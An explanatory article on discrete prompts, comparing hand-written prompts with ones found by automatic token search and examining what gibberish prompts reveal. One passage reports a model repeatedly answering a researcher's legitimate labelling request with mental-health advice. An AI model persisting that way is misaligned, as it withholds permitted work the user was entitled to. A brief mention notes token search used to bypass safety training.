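# Discrete Prompts for Language Models: Hand-Written and Automatically Generated Prompts, and What Can Be Learned by Reading Them

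## What a discrete prompt is and what it means to read one

A prompt is the text, or other input, that a person or a program gives to a language model to steer its output. "Write a poem about trees" is a prompt, and so is a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation a customer has with a chatbot. A language model is a program trained to continue text. Given the beginning of a document, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats. Training on large amounts of text enables the model to do many tasks, so people can often get it to do one by choosing the right beginning instead of retraining it.

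Ordinary prompts are discrete, meaning that they consist of symbols from a fixed list. Anyone who has such a prompt can read it and change a word. Around 2021, researchers also began steering models with continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm learns and that don't correspond to words. Discrete prompts appeal to people who audit models because they can read the text that steers the model. It is less clear how much they can learn from reading it, which depends on more than whether the words make sense.

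### Tokens, vectors and two kinds of prompt

Before a model processes any text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, word pieces and symbols from a fixed vocabulary V that typically has tens of thousands of entries. The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector of d numbers called the token's embedding, and everything after the lookup is arithmetic on these vectors.

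The model then produces its output one token at a time, each conditional on everything before it. With a prompt P, an input x (a film review, say) and an output y of n tokens, the probability of the output is

p(y | P, x) = p(y₁ | P, x) · p(y₂ | P, x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | P, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Prompting works because P appears in every factor. The weights, the learned numbers inside the model, stay the same, and only the condition changes. Li and Liang (2021) give an example in *Prefix-Tuning*: putting "Barack" in front makes the model assign a much higher probability to "Obama".

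A discrete prompt of length k is a sequence of k tokens from the vocabulary V, or an element of V^k. The tokens don't have to make sense together, so a sentence and a string of random tokens both qualify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ discrete prompts of length ten, or about 10⁴⁷, which is too many to try. There is also no gradient to follow from one prompt to a better one, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "great" and a prompt therefore can't be adjusted by a tiny amount to see whether it improves.

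A continuous prompt of the same length skips the table and puts k free vectors of dimension d where the embeddings would have gone. Here small nudges exist. An algorithm can compute how the error on some training examples changes with each of the k × d numbers, shift them all a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat, which is gradient descent. (Gradients can also suggest which token to swap in a discrete prompt, but every step then has to land on a real token.)

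Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, did this with Google's T5 models and named the method prompt tuning. They froze the model and trained only a matrix prepended to the embedded input. For the largest T5, with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five positions has 20,480 trainable numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning matched retraining the entire model for the largest T5 but not for smaller ones. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient ways of adapting models, gives about 10 billion weights as the size at which prompt tuning catches up.

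Li and Liang's prefix tuning places free vectors at every layer of the network, not only at the input, and again keeps the model's own weights frozen. On one task, turning tables of restaurant data into sentences, the full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references, while ten trainable positions at the input alone scored 62.2. Li and Liang rank discrete prompts as the least expressive, free input vectors next, and prefixes as the most expressive. Every discrete prompt is also a point in the continuous space, given by its tokens' rows in the embedding table, so the best continuous prompt of a given length must fit the training data at least as well as the best discrete one. Gradient descent may not find that best prompt, however, and *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of the early literature, notes that with little data prefix tuning is more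 sensitive to its starting values than discrete prompts of real words are.

In 2021, readable prompts also performed clearly worse than tuned ones. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with a hand-written prompt containing a few examples. Lester and colleagues beat that score with a tuned prompt on a T5 model less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's size. Plain instructions did even worse on most models of the time. Li and Liang found that GPT-2 and BART failed when asked to summarise a table in one sentence, and that only GPT-3 could follow the instruction.

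In exchange, discrete prompts are easier to use and edit. Learning a continuous prompt requires access to the model's weights, because the error signal has to travel back through them, but anyone can write a discrete prompt without that access. A customer using a commercial model through a text interface can send it any discrete prompt but can't send a matrix. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop discussing prices can add a sentence about prices to a discrete prompt. If the prompt is a 5 × 4,096 matrix, the only practical way to make that edit is to train it again.

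Transfer between models is less clear-cut. A continuous prompt is specific to the model that produced it, because another model has a different embedding table and often a different embedding dimension d. A discrete prompt can be given to another model unchanged, but it may not work there. When Lester and colleagues tried GPT-3's hand-written prompts on their T5 models, performance was far below that of GPT-3 models of comparable size. They suggest that differences in training data and architecture may explain the gap.

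### How people write prompts

Some of the early hand-written prompts were fill-in-the-blank templates, which suited models trained to restore missing words. To classify a film review, a researcher would append "It was ___." and check whether the model assigned a higher probability to "great" or "terrible" in the gap. For models that continue text, putting the request first is more natural. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative:" followed by a slot for the tweet. Strictly, this is a template, a function that returns a different prompt for each tweet.

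A worked example can replace the instruction. Given "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:", a model will usually supply the Spanish word, even though the prompt doesn't contain the word "translate". Prompt writers also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, assign it a role, specify an output format, or provide background it could not otherwise have. In a deployed product, much of this goes into the system prompt, where it applies to every user.

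Few people get a prompt right the first time. The usual cycle is to run the template on a set of inputs, score the outputs, read the failures, reword, and run it again. Written as mathematics, the writer is looking for the template T that maximises the expected score S over a dataset of inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ:

T* = argmax_T E[ S( p(· | T(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) ]

The same formula describes automatic optimisers that use a language model to reword the prompt. Rewording by hand is slow, and *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, warns that writing a fully specified prompt can take significant time and cause some frustration.

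Schulhoff and colleagues documented one such effort in unusual detail. The survey's lead author, working as the prompt engineer, had to get a model to decide whether posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts expressed "entrapment", the sense that there is no way out of an unbearable situation. He had 121 posts that trained coders had already labelled. His first scored prompt listed ten feelings that characterise entrapment, followed by the post and the question "Is this entrapment? Yes or no." With this prompt, the model caught every case of entrapment (a recall of 1.0), but three out of four of its positive answers were wrong (a precision of 0.25). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.40.

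For the first revision, he inserted ten posts with their correct labels. F1 rose to 0.45, with recall at 0.91 and precision at 0.30. That gain is hard to interpret, because rerunning an identical prompt could change F1 by up to 0.04 even with the randomness settings at zero.

The second revision was a response to one mislabelled post, the twelfth, whose writer had ten days to leave their home. The model had labelled it as entrapment and the coders had not. When the engineer asked about this, the model's answer was that the person's circumstances suggested a sense of being trapped. So he added an emphatic line, "Only label the post as entrapment if they explicitly say that they feel trapped". He also replaced the ten examples with this one post, annotated to show which reasoning to avoid, and pasted in an email about the project's goals. F1 fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.33.

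The engineer kept the line anyway. A later version, with ten examples, each with written reasoning, reached 0.53, the best result in 47 steps and about 20 hours of work. But the line was a mistake. Clinical experts who looked at the posts found that people can express entrapment implicitly, and in this setting a missed case may do far more harm than a false alarm. He had raised the score by moving towards the wrong criterion. This is a strong argument for discrete prompts, because a clinician who reads that line can see the problem and object to it, while nobody could have found the same mistake in a matrix.

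### Readable, faithful, complete

In two episodes of this case, reading the prompt would not have helped anyone, which shows that "interpretable" covers several properties. Lester and colleagues describe an ideally interpretable prompt as natural language that clearly describes the task, explicitly asks for a result, and makes it easy to understand why the model behaved as it did. A prompt can have some of these properties without the others.

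In this section, a prompt is *readable* if a person can understand its text as language, *faithful* if the text states what the model's behaviour depends on, and *complete* if it accounts for all of the behaviour in question, leaving none of it to the model's weights. A person can judge readability by reading the prompt. Testing faithfulness requires removing or replacing part of the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the text suggests it should. Completeness is the hardest to check. Strictly speaking, no prompt is complete, since even "positive or negative" relies on what the model learned about those words in training. It is more useful to ask whether anything in the text accounts for a particular behaviour, such as a refusal or a slant in the answers.

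The gibberish prompts that automatic search finds tend not to state the task either, so showing a case where only readability fails takes a contrived example. Suppose a developer writes the tweet instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. If the model decodes the string and follows the instruction, the prompt is as faithful and complete as the English version, but a person can't read it. This is easy to fix, since anyone can decode the string.

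The email also illustrates the problem of faithfulness. The engineer accidentally pasted it into the prompt twice, and when he deleted the second copy, F1 dropped from 0.53 to 0.45 and recall from 0.86 to 0.74. Both versions are readable and say the same thing, and any sensible reviewer would have removed the duplicate as a mistake, yet the model behaved differently. The model was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the prompt and is not a problem of completeness. However, the difference involves few posts. There were 121 in total, and the recall and precision of the first prompt imply that at most about thirty were positive, so the drop in recall amounts to at most four posts.

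*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides firmer evidence that readable text need not state the task. Shi and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would help GPT-2 label film reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty on improbable text. One resulting prompt, the fragment *Kubrick, "The Shining*, raised accuracy to 87.5%, from 66.5% with no added prompt. A string of gibberish found without the penalty reached 87.6%. A reader who recognised the film would have little reason to expect its title and director to improve sentiment classification by 21 points. Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts tend to share a topic with the task and to correct the model's prior bias towards one of the two label words. Another of their prompts, little more than the word "disappointing", reached 84.4%, though a reader might reasonably expect it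 to make the model call every film bad. These fragments are also incomplete as statements of the task, because distinguishing praise from complaint still depends on the model's weights and the fixed template around the fragments.

Readable prompts so often leave part of the output unexplained that people rarely notice. "Write a poem about trees" is readable, and the poem does depend on the request for trees, but the metre, length and mood come from training. The entrapment project met a more awkward case before it had any scores. The engineer supplied the description and asked for a label, and the model responded with advice to seek mental health support. It kept giving this advice after he moved the instructions from the system prompt to the user's message, added ten examples, and took the description out again. When he changed the names of the labels, the model often replied that there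 was not enough information, so the wording was having some effect. But nothing in the text accounted for the advice, and an auditor who had only the prompt would have had no reason to predict it. The advice stopped when he switched to another version of GPT-4, which gave one-word answers. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the "guard rails" of some models, which means it came from the weights.

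The literature does not use these words consistently. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, ("soft" is another word for continuous) propose two criteria for learned prompts, faithfulness and scrutability, and their faithfulness is a different property from the one defined above. They start from the fact that one can turn a continuous prompt into text by replacing each vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. A prompt is faithful in their sense if this printout is a good stand-in for the vectors. They offer three ways to measure that: how far the vectors lie from their nearest tokens, how much the model's outputs change when the tokens replace the vectors, and how much performance on the task changes. The first of these, for a prompt of vectors p₁ to p_k and an embedding table E, is

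Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ min over v in V of D(E(v), pᵢ)²

where D is a distance such as the Euclidean one. In a discrete prompt every vector already is a row of the table, so Δ is zero, and the other two measures are zero as well. Any discrete prompt whatsoever passes. The criterion guarantees that the text on the page is the text the model received, which is worth having and which a continuous prompt cannot offer. It carries no information about whether the text states what the behaviour depends on.

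Scrutability is close to readability, and Patel and colleagues measure it by perplexity under a larger model, GPT2-XL:

perplexity = exp( −(1/k) Σᵢ log p(Pᵢ | P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁) )

where Pᵢ is now the i-th token of the printout. The value is low when each token is a likely continuation of the ones before. This is fluency standing in for a human reader, and their own experiment shows how poor a substitute it can be. They took RLPrompt, a method that trains a small network by reinforcement learning to propose prompt tokens, and added a reward for low perplexity. The task was again to label film reviews, this time with DistilGPT2, a very small model. Without the extra reward the method found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave an accuracy of 0.81. With a small weight on perplexity it found "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", at 0.71. With perplexity as the only goal, accuracy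 fell to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. One of the 15-token prompts consisted mostly of the word "Manager" over and over, since a repeated word is easy to predict and therefore scores as fluent.

Patel and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance trade off against each other, but that seems too strong as a general claim. When Shi and colleagues added their fluency penalty to ten-token prompts for GPT-2 large, average accuracy rose on all three of their datasets, for example from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon product reviews. The two groups used different models and search methods, and both used models that are tiny by current standards, so the effect of fluency on performance probably depends on the set-up. Making the prompts more fluent did not make them describe the task in either set of experiments.

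## How searching over tokens produces prompts nobody can read

The gibberish prompts quoted so far came from token search, a family of methods that try out tokens in a prompt and keep the ones that raise the model's score on the task. Unless someone adds a readability term to the score, a string of word fragments that scores half a point higher than an English sentence will replace it. Several groups have added such a term, with mixed results. Researchers have also used token search to try to bypass the safety training of language models.

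### How AutoPrompt chooses a token

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out what language models had learned in training. They reasoned that if a model fills the gap in "Obama was born in ___" correctly under some prompt, it must have stored the fact, whereas a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad. Each prompt therefore gives a lower bound on what the model has stored, and a better prompt gives a tighter bound. The prompt doesn't have to be readable for this purpose.

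The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which restore missing words. To classify a film review, the input is the review, a few trigger slots and a blank. The search fills the trigger slots with tokens, the same ones for every review, and the model assigns a probability to each word that could go in the blank. Each label y has its own set of words V_y, and its probability is the sum over that set:

p(y | x, P) = Σ over w in V_y of p(blank = w | x, P)

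A separate automatic procedure picks these label words, and they can be as odd as the prompts. One set for "positive" consisted of "partnership", "extraordinary" and the word piece "bla".

The search for trigger tokens then runs as follows:

1. Put a placeholder token in every trigger slot.
2. Pick a slot. On a batch of labelled examples, compute g, the gradient of log p(y | x, P) with respect to the embedding of the token now in that slot.
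3. Take the dot product of g with the embedding w of every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the k tokens with the highest values. For film reviews, Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100.
4. Put each shortlisted token into the slot in turn, run the model on a different batch, and record the actual likelihood of the correct labels.
5. Keep the best token and go on to another slot.

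After each round the program scores the current prompt on held-out examples, and its final output is the best prompt from the whole search.

The dot product in step 3 comes from a first-order approximation. If e is the embedding now in the slot and L is the log-likelihood of the correct label, then

L(w) ≈ L(e) + (w − e) · g

L(e) and e · g are the same for every candidate, so ranking tokens by w · g ranks them by predicted likelihood. Scoring the entire vocabulary this way takes about as much compute as running the model once forwards and once backwards, while exact scoring would take a separate run for every token. But the approximation is only reliable close to e, and other tokens are usually not that close, so the search needs step 4.

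A small invented case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions and that the log-likelihood depends on the embedding (a, b) in the slot like this:

L(a, b) = −0.1 − (a − 1)² − ½(b − 1)²

The slot currently holds "film", at (0.5, 0), where the gradient g is (1, 1). There are three candidates to replace it.

| Token | Embedding | w · g | Predicted change in L | Exact L | Probability of correct label |
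|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film (current) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gazette | (2.5, 0.5) | 3.0 | +2.5 | −2.48 | 0.08 |
| utterly | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.8 | +1.3 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| of | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.15 | 0.32 |

"Gazette" has the highest first-order prediction by a clear margin. It lies far away in a direction where the log-likelihood rises at first, and a straight-line prediction doesn't include the slope's reversal once *a* passes 1. The predicted log-likelihood is −0.85 + 2.5 = 1.65, which is impossible because the logarithm of a probability can't be above zero. With k = 2, the shortlist is "Gazette" and "utterly". Exact evaluation gives 0.08 for "Gazette" and 0.80 for "utterly", so "utterly" goes into the slot. A search that used the gradient alone would have chosen "Gazette" and made the prompt much worse.

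Neither calculation depends on whether the new token makes sense next to its neighbours. The neighbouring tokens matter only through their effect on the label, and over many swaps the prompt moves towards the mixture of tokens with the best combined effect.

### AutoPrompt against hand-written templates

On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt and 85.2% with a hand-written template. BERT reached 82.3% and 63.2%, respectively. RoBERTa's best prompt, placed between the review and the blank, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

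The comparison favored the search, though. The hand-written prompt was a single template, "this movie was ___", with "terrible" and "fantastic" as the label words, which Shin and colleagues wrote before running the search. The search had a full training set, two days on eight graphics cards to try different settings, and up to five words per label. Going from one automatically chosen label word to three raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the whole gap between the two RoBERTa prompts was 6.2 points. Part of that gap probably didn't come from the trigger tokens, but subtracting these numbers won't show how much, because a single word chosen by hand may be better than a single word chosen automatically.

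The second test was LAMA, a benchmark that presents facts as sentences with a missing word. With LAMA's hand-written templates, the model ranked the right word first 31.1% of the time. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had already raised this to 39.6% by mining and paraphrasing alternative templates and combining their answers. AutoPrompt reached 43.3% with one prompt per type of fact. These figures are averages, and results differ widely between types of fact, as these BERT results show (X is the subject, and the model has to supply Y).

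| Fact | Hand-written template | Correct | AutoPrompt's version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a team | X plays in Y position | 0.5% | X played colors skier ↔ defensive Y | 41.7% |
| Native language | The native language of X is Y | 74.5% | X PA communerug speaks proper Y | 84.9% |
| Place of death | X died in Y | 32.1% | X reorganizationotype photographic studio in Y | 33.5% |
| Capital | X is the capital of Y | 81.1% | X boasts native territory traditionally called Y | 63.3% |

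The hand-written template beats AutoPrompt's prompt or comes close when a short English sentence clearly specifies the fact, as with capitals. It does worst with "plays in Y position", which hardly indicates that the subject is sport, so some of AutoPrompt's advantage comes from being compared with poor templates. A person might have closed much of that gap by adding the word "defensive".

A prompt that the search fits to known facts can also score better by making common answers more likely, without retrieving anything about X. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data, to keep the search from putting answers into the prompt. They still found that, on unbalanced data, the prompts often just raise the likelihood of the majority label. On two datasets that test for paraphrase and entailment, neither the hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt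 did much better than chance.

These results are from 2020 and come from models that could not follow a plain instruction. Shin and colleagues list the lack of interpretability among AutoPrompt's limitations. Some of the prompts contain words related to their task, such as "striker", "baseman" and "defensive" in a prompt about team positions, but nobody could reliably work out from the text what the prompt is for.

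### A continuous copy and a trained policy

AutoPrompt has to run the model once for each shortlisted token. It takes less compute to treat the prompt as continuous, take a gradient step, and replace each resulting vector with the nearest token, but this tends to get stuck. For example, if two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient at 0 moves the prompt 0.2 to the right, the nearest token is still the one at 0, so the prompt goes back to 0 after every step.

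Wen, Jain and colleagues, in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, a 2023 conference paper, avoid this by keeping a continuous copy that they never round during the search. They call the method PEZ. If P is the continuous copy and γ the step size, each step is

P′ = Proj(P)  (replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding)
g = gradient of the task loss at P′
P ← P − γg

The method computes the gradient at P′ but applies the update to P, so the model only ever processes real tokens. In the example, the copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1 and the prompt changes. A final rounding gives the output. The idea comes from work on training networks whose weights can take only a few values.

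PEZ makes the search simpler and less sensitive to the step size, but it does not in itself make the prompts more readable. Wen and colleagues mostly used it to find prompts for image generators, and they describe the results as human-readable mixtures of real words and gibberish. The prompt for a picture of a campfire under a night sky contained "milkyway" and "campfire", along with "prevmaverick" and "ecuador". Even the recognisable words can mislead. In a prompt that produced a surfer inside a wave, "assaulted" was unnecessary, while the non-word "regrann" was needed for a coherent picture.

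The results for text were harder to read. Wen and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts for GPT-2 large on three classification tasks, and none of the methods they compared produced coherent English. When they cut the length to three tokens and gave the search only a few labelled news articles, many prompts were still gibberish, but many were not, including "Blog Revolution analyze". A three-token prompt is more likely to be coherent than a ten-token one, though. PEZ also doesn't always find a prompt that works. When Patel and colleagues tried it on yes/no reading questions with T5-small, accuracy was 38%, the same as with no prompt, while continuous prompts reached 62%.

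*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to find prompts without the task model's gradients. Patel and colleagues later added a reward for low perplexity to this method. A small network, called the policy, writes the prompts. It is distilGPT-2 with one added component of about 3 million trainable weights, and the rest is frozen. The policy writes a prompt one token at a time, the task model runs with that prompt, and the policy receives a reward for the result. The rewards raise the probability of token choices that led to good prompts. After training, Deng and colleagues discard the policy and keep the prompt.

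For classification, the reward depends on the gap between the correct label c and its closest rival:

Gap = p(c) − max over other labels c′ of p(c′)

The gap is positive if the model's answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Deng and colleagues multiply positive gaps by 200 and negative gaps by 180, then average over the training examples. They were worried that the policy would learn prompts that push every input towards one label. Such prompts could look better than they are if the reward used only the probability of the correct label.

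With 16 labelled examples per class, RLPrompt's five-token prompts for RoBERTa-large averaged 75.8% on seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6% for hand-written templates and 56.7% for AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt's advantage over hand-written text therefore seems to depend on having plenty of labelled data.

RLPrompt's prompts are no more readable than AutoPrompt's, even though a language model trained on ordinary text writes them and only a small part of that model changes during training. One prompt for sorting news, "imentariesariesaryary", reached about 80% accuracy. Prompts for rewriting negative restaurant reviews as positive ones, and vice versa, had an average perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2. Training rewarded only results, and it moved the prompt-writing model away from normal English wherever that raised the reward.

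### Putting fluency into the search

The obvious remedy is to penalise improbable text. Shi and colleagues did this with FluentPrompt, the method behind the Kubrick prompt. Its update, for prompt embeddings e, is

e ← Proj( e − η∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) · z )

where η is the step size, z is random noise from a normal distribution, and β sets the amount of noise, which shrinks as the search goes on. (The name for this kind of noisy descent is Langevin dynamics.) The quantity to minimise combines the task with fluency:

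E = −λ_task log p(y | e, x) − λ_fluency log p(e)

The two weights add up to 1, and p(e) is the probability of the prompt as a piece of text. Shi and colleagues added the noise because they wanted a large and varied collection of good prompts to analyse, and plain descent would return similar ones. The noise increased the variety of words in the prompts with little loss of accuracy.

FluentPrompt makes prompts more probable, but most of them are still hardly fluent. For ten-token prompts on film reviews, the average log-perplexity fell from 13.75 to 9.86. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 900,000 to 19,000, so the model was still as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 19,000 equally likely ones. The Kubrick fragment, with five tokens, has a perplexity of 13. Among the example prompts for sorting news, the one with the lowest perplexity,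 2.4, is part of the address of a wiki page about superheroes. A model can easily predict a string that occurs often on the web, even if it isn't a sentence.

For the review-rewriting task, Deng and colleagues also tried restricting the policy at each position to the 20 tokens that GPT-2 ranked as most likely. The prompts' perplexity fell from 254,000 to 82, and they became recognisable English, such as "I love my life (" for making a review positive. But the combined score for keeping the content, changing the sentiment and writing grammatically dropped from 61.4 to about 47. The prompts express a mood but contain no instruction to rewrite anything, and most of the drop came from rewrites that no longer preserved the original content.

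Deng and colleagues also tested three hand-written prompts in the same experiment, and the best one scored 62.3, level with the best gibberish prompts, which scored 62.8 and 62.6. It introduced the review with "Here is some text" and then a rewrite "which is more positive". The other two scored 50.5 and 47.4. A prompt can therefore be readable without losing about 15 points on this task. The restricted search could not have found the best hand-written prompt, because the policy had five tokens and that prompt is several times longer. At that length the search could produce a fluent fragment or an effective string, but there may not be enough room to state the task in English.

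Adding a fluency term to PEZ barely changed its accuracy on film reviews, which was 88.05% with the term and 88.12% without it. The prompts produced with the term were still incoherent, and one began "negative vibeThis immatureollywood".

### The missing prior

Deng and colleagues took the success of gibberish as a sign that language models use prompts differently from people. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, offer a statistical explanation of why searches return gibberish in the first place. They consider a simplified problem, in which one has an answer a, such as "Roger Federer", and wants a question q that leads the model to give it. Token search minimises

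−log P(a | q)

This problem is badly posed because a vast number of strings make the answer likely, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the readable ones. As a rough estimate, if English leaves about 20 reasonable choices at each position, only around 10¹³ of the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts are readable, or one in 10³⁴. Even if a readable string is far more likely to work than a random one, the best string out of 10⁴⁷ will almost certainly be gibberish.

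Bayes' rule gives the probability that q was the question, given the answer:

P(q | a) = P(a | q) · P(q) / P(a)

P(q) is the prior, the probability of q as a piece of language before anyone considers the answer. A language model can compute it token by token, as it does for an output. P(a) is the same for every q, so finding the most probable question means minimising

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

Token search drops the second term, which amounts to treating every string of tokens as equally plausible. To see the effect of restoring the term, suppose a gibberish string makes the answer 90% likely and an English question makes it 60% likely. Both are ten tokens long, and the average probability per token is 1 in 10,000 for the gibberish and 1 in 20 for the English.

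| Prompt | P(a given q) | −ln P(a given q) | −ln P(q) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.9 | 0.11 | 92.10 | 92.21 |
| English question | 0.6 | 0.51 | 29.96 | 30.47 |

The search picks the prompt with the lower value. The gibberish is lower by 0.4 on the first term alone, but adding the prior makes the English question lower by almost 62.

This is a convincing account of the one-answer problem, but it applies less well to classification, where the search is for one prompt that works on N labelled examples. Bayes' rule then adds up N likelihood terms but still includes the prior only once. If the gibberish keeps its advantage of 0.405 on every example, it overtakes the English again at 154 examples, where its total advantage of 154 × 0.405 exceeds the prior's 62. In FluentPrompt, the best fluency weight was 0.003, against 0.997 for the task. If the task term is an average over examples,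 the prior would have that weight with about 330 examples. With tens of thousands, the prior would hardly count, and a gibberish string with even a tiny real advantage would be the correct answer to the problem as stated. Getting a readable prompt would then require giving fluency more weight than Bayes' rule does.

The explanation also covers only the search, not why a model responds to gibberish with the right answer at all.

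### Sampling questions instead of optimising them

Nando Tezoh and colleagues don't look for the single best question. They draw questions at random in proportion to P(a | q) · P(q), using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The procedure begins with a draft from a reverse model, a copy of the language model that they trained on text in reverse order, so that it can start from an answer and write a question backwards. Then it makes small edits. With probability 0.6 it replaces one or two tokens, with probability 0.2 it inserts one, and with probability 0.2 it deletes one. New tokens come from a language model's own predictions for that position. The program accepts an edit from q to q′ with probability

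min( 1, [π(q′) · Q(q | q′)] / [π(q) · Q(q′ | q)] )

Here π(q) is P(a | q) · P(q), and Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing q′ when the current question is q. The Q terms correct for some edits being more likely to be proposed than others. If they cancel, the program always accepts an edit that raises π and accepts an edit that halves π half of the time. Accepting some worse edits lets it move away from a mediocre question. In practice it accepted about 2% of edits.

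The test used 371 question-answer pairs from NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions, and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The sampled questions were more fluent than those from any other method and the closest in fluency to the human-written questions, but they made the target answer slightly less likely than the human-written questions did. Gradient-guided token search without the prior made the answer much more likely than the human-written questions did, using strings like "RED pellet" followed by fragments of several languages.

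Even with the prior added, the same token search still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for Federer. When it started from the reverse model's draft, it came close to the sampler on both fluency and confidence. So leaving out the prior can't be the only reason for unreadable prompts. Readable prompts are also hard to reach from a random start, presumably because one sensible token surrounded by noise barely raises P(q).

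In *BayesPrompt*, a language model acting as judge compared the questions from each method and picked the sampler's as the most plausible match for the answer in 329 of 371 cases. PEZ won 23, plain token search 13 and token search with the prior 6. But the sampler started from a fluent draft, while the other three methods started from random tokens. The judge was also instructed to consider naturalness and the absence of non-English characters. The result shows that the sampled questions read better, but not how much of that is due to the sampling.

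Some of the sampled questions don't read well either. For the two sides in the First World War, the sampler returned "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", listed next to the answer "France". For Federer, where the original question was about the most Wimbledon singles titles, it returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". A reader would take this for a question about an award in 2018, but the model may be responding to little more than "men's", "won" and "tennis". The prior favours text that resembles a question, but it has no term for whether the question's details relate to the answer.

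## What experiments find inside unreadable prompts

To learn why models respond to gibberish as if it were English, several groups have deleted, swapped and shuffled tokens in such prompts and recorded how the output changed. They found that parts of these prompts make sense to someone who already knows the output. Continuous prompts have no tokens to delete, so researchers have tried to translate them into text, but a translation can read well and still describe the wrong task.

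### English prompts and their gibberish twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from ordinary English prompts and searched for gibberish with the same effect. Any prompt gives each possible response d some probability, so they compared an English prompt p* with a candidate p by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

KL(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

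The average is over responses that the model generates when given p*. The divergence is zero only if each response has the same probability under both prompts.

In practice, Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 responses to the English prompt. The first term doesn't depend on p, so the search only has to minimise

−Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p)

This is the usual token-search objective, again without a prior, but with 100 responses instead of one. The search used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a successor to AutoPrompt that considers swaps at every position in each round. For comparison, GPT-4 generated a guess at the prompt from the same 100 responses.

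| English prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL | Gibberish twin | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

If these are natural logarithms, a typical response to the English prompt about stars is about 80 times less likely under the gibberish and 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's question. These factors compound over the whole response, and for a 100-token response they average about 4.5% and 18% per token.

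Surprisingly, the gibberish is closer to the original than a good paraphrase is, but the divergence also counts differences that a person might not care about. A question may get a shorter answer than an instruction, or one with a different opening, and either difference is enough to raise the divergence. GPT-4 also made only one guess, while the search could follow gradients. On 100 instructions for the chat model Vicuna-7B, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

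The twins are also easier to understand than they look. The one about soil keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and it includes "két", Hungarian for "two", a detail missing from GPT-4's guess. Another twin, for a prompt about problems that could arise from using AI, combines "problem", a Russian word for "which" without its last letter, the Danish for "will", and "caused". A reader who knows enough languages could work out roughly what it asks for.

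This may partly explain why the twins transfer so well to other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the original English prompt. Vicuna-7B itself got the top mark for 71 twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. The searches all started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and a capable model may be able to reconstruct the request from the words that remain. The test is also looser than the divergence, because a response can answer the prompt without resembling Vicuna's usual response. Melamed and colleagues measured transfer by divergence within Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. Twins found on large models worked well on small ones, but twins found on small models worked less well on large ones.

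The results of shuffling the tokens differed between models. On the Pythia models, shuffling changed the effect of the English prompt more than that of its twin in practically every pair. On Mistral-7B, the twins were usually more sensitive, and on Vicuna there was no significant difference.

Melamed and colleagues also tested whether only the few recognisable words in a twin affect the model's output. They replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with the token for an unknown word. This generally had a larger effect on the twins than on the English prompts, so they concluded that the odd-looking tokens matter too.

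### Deleting and replacing tokens

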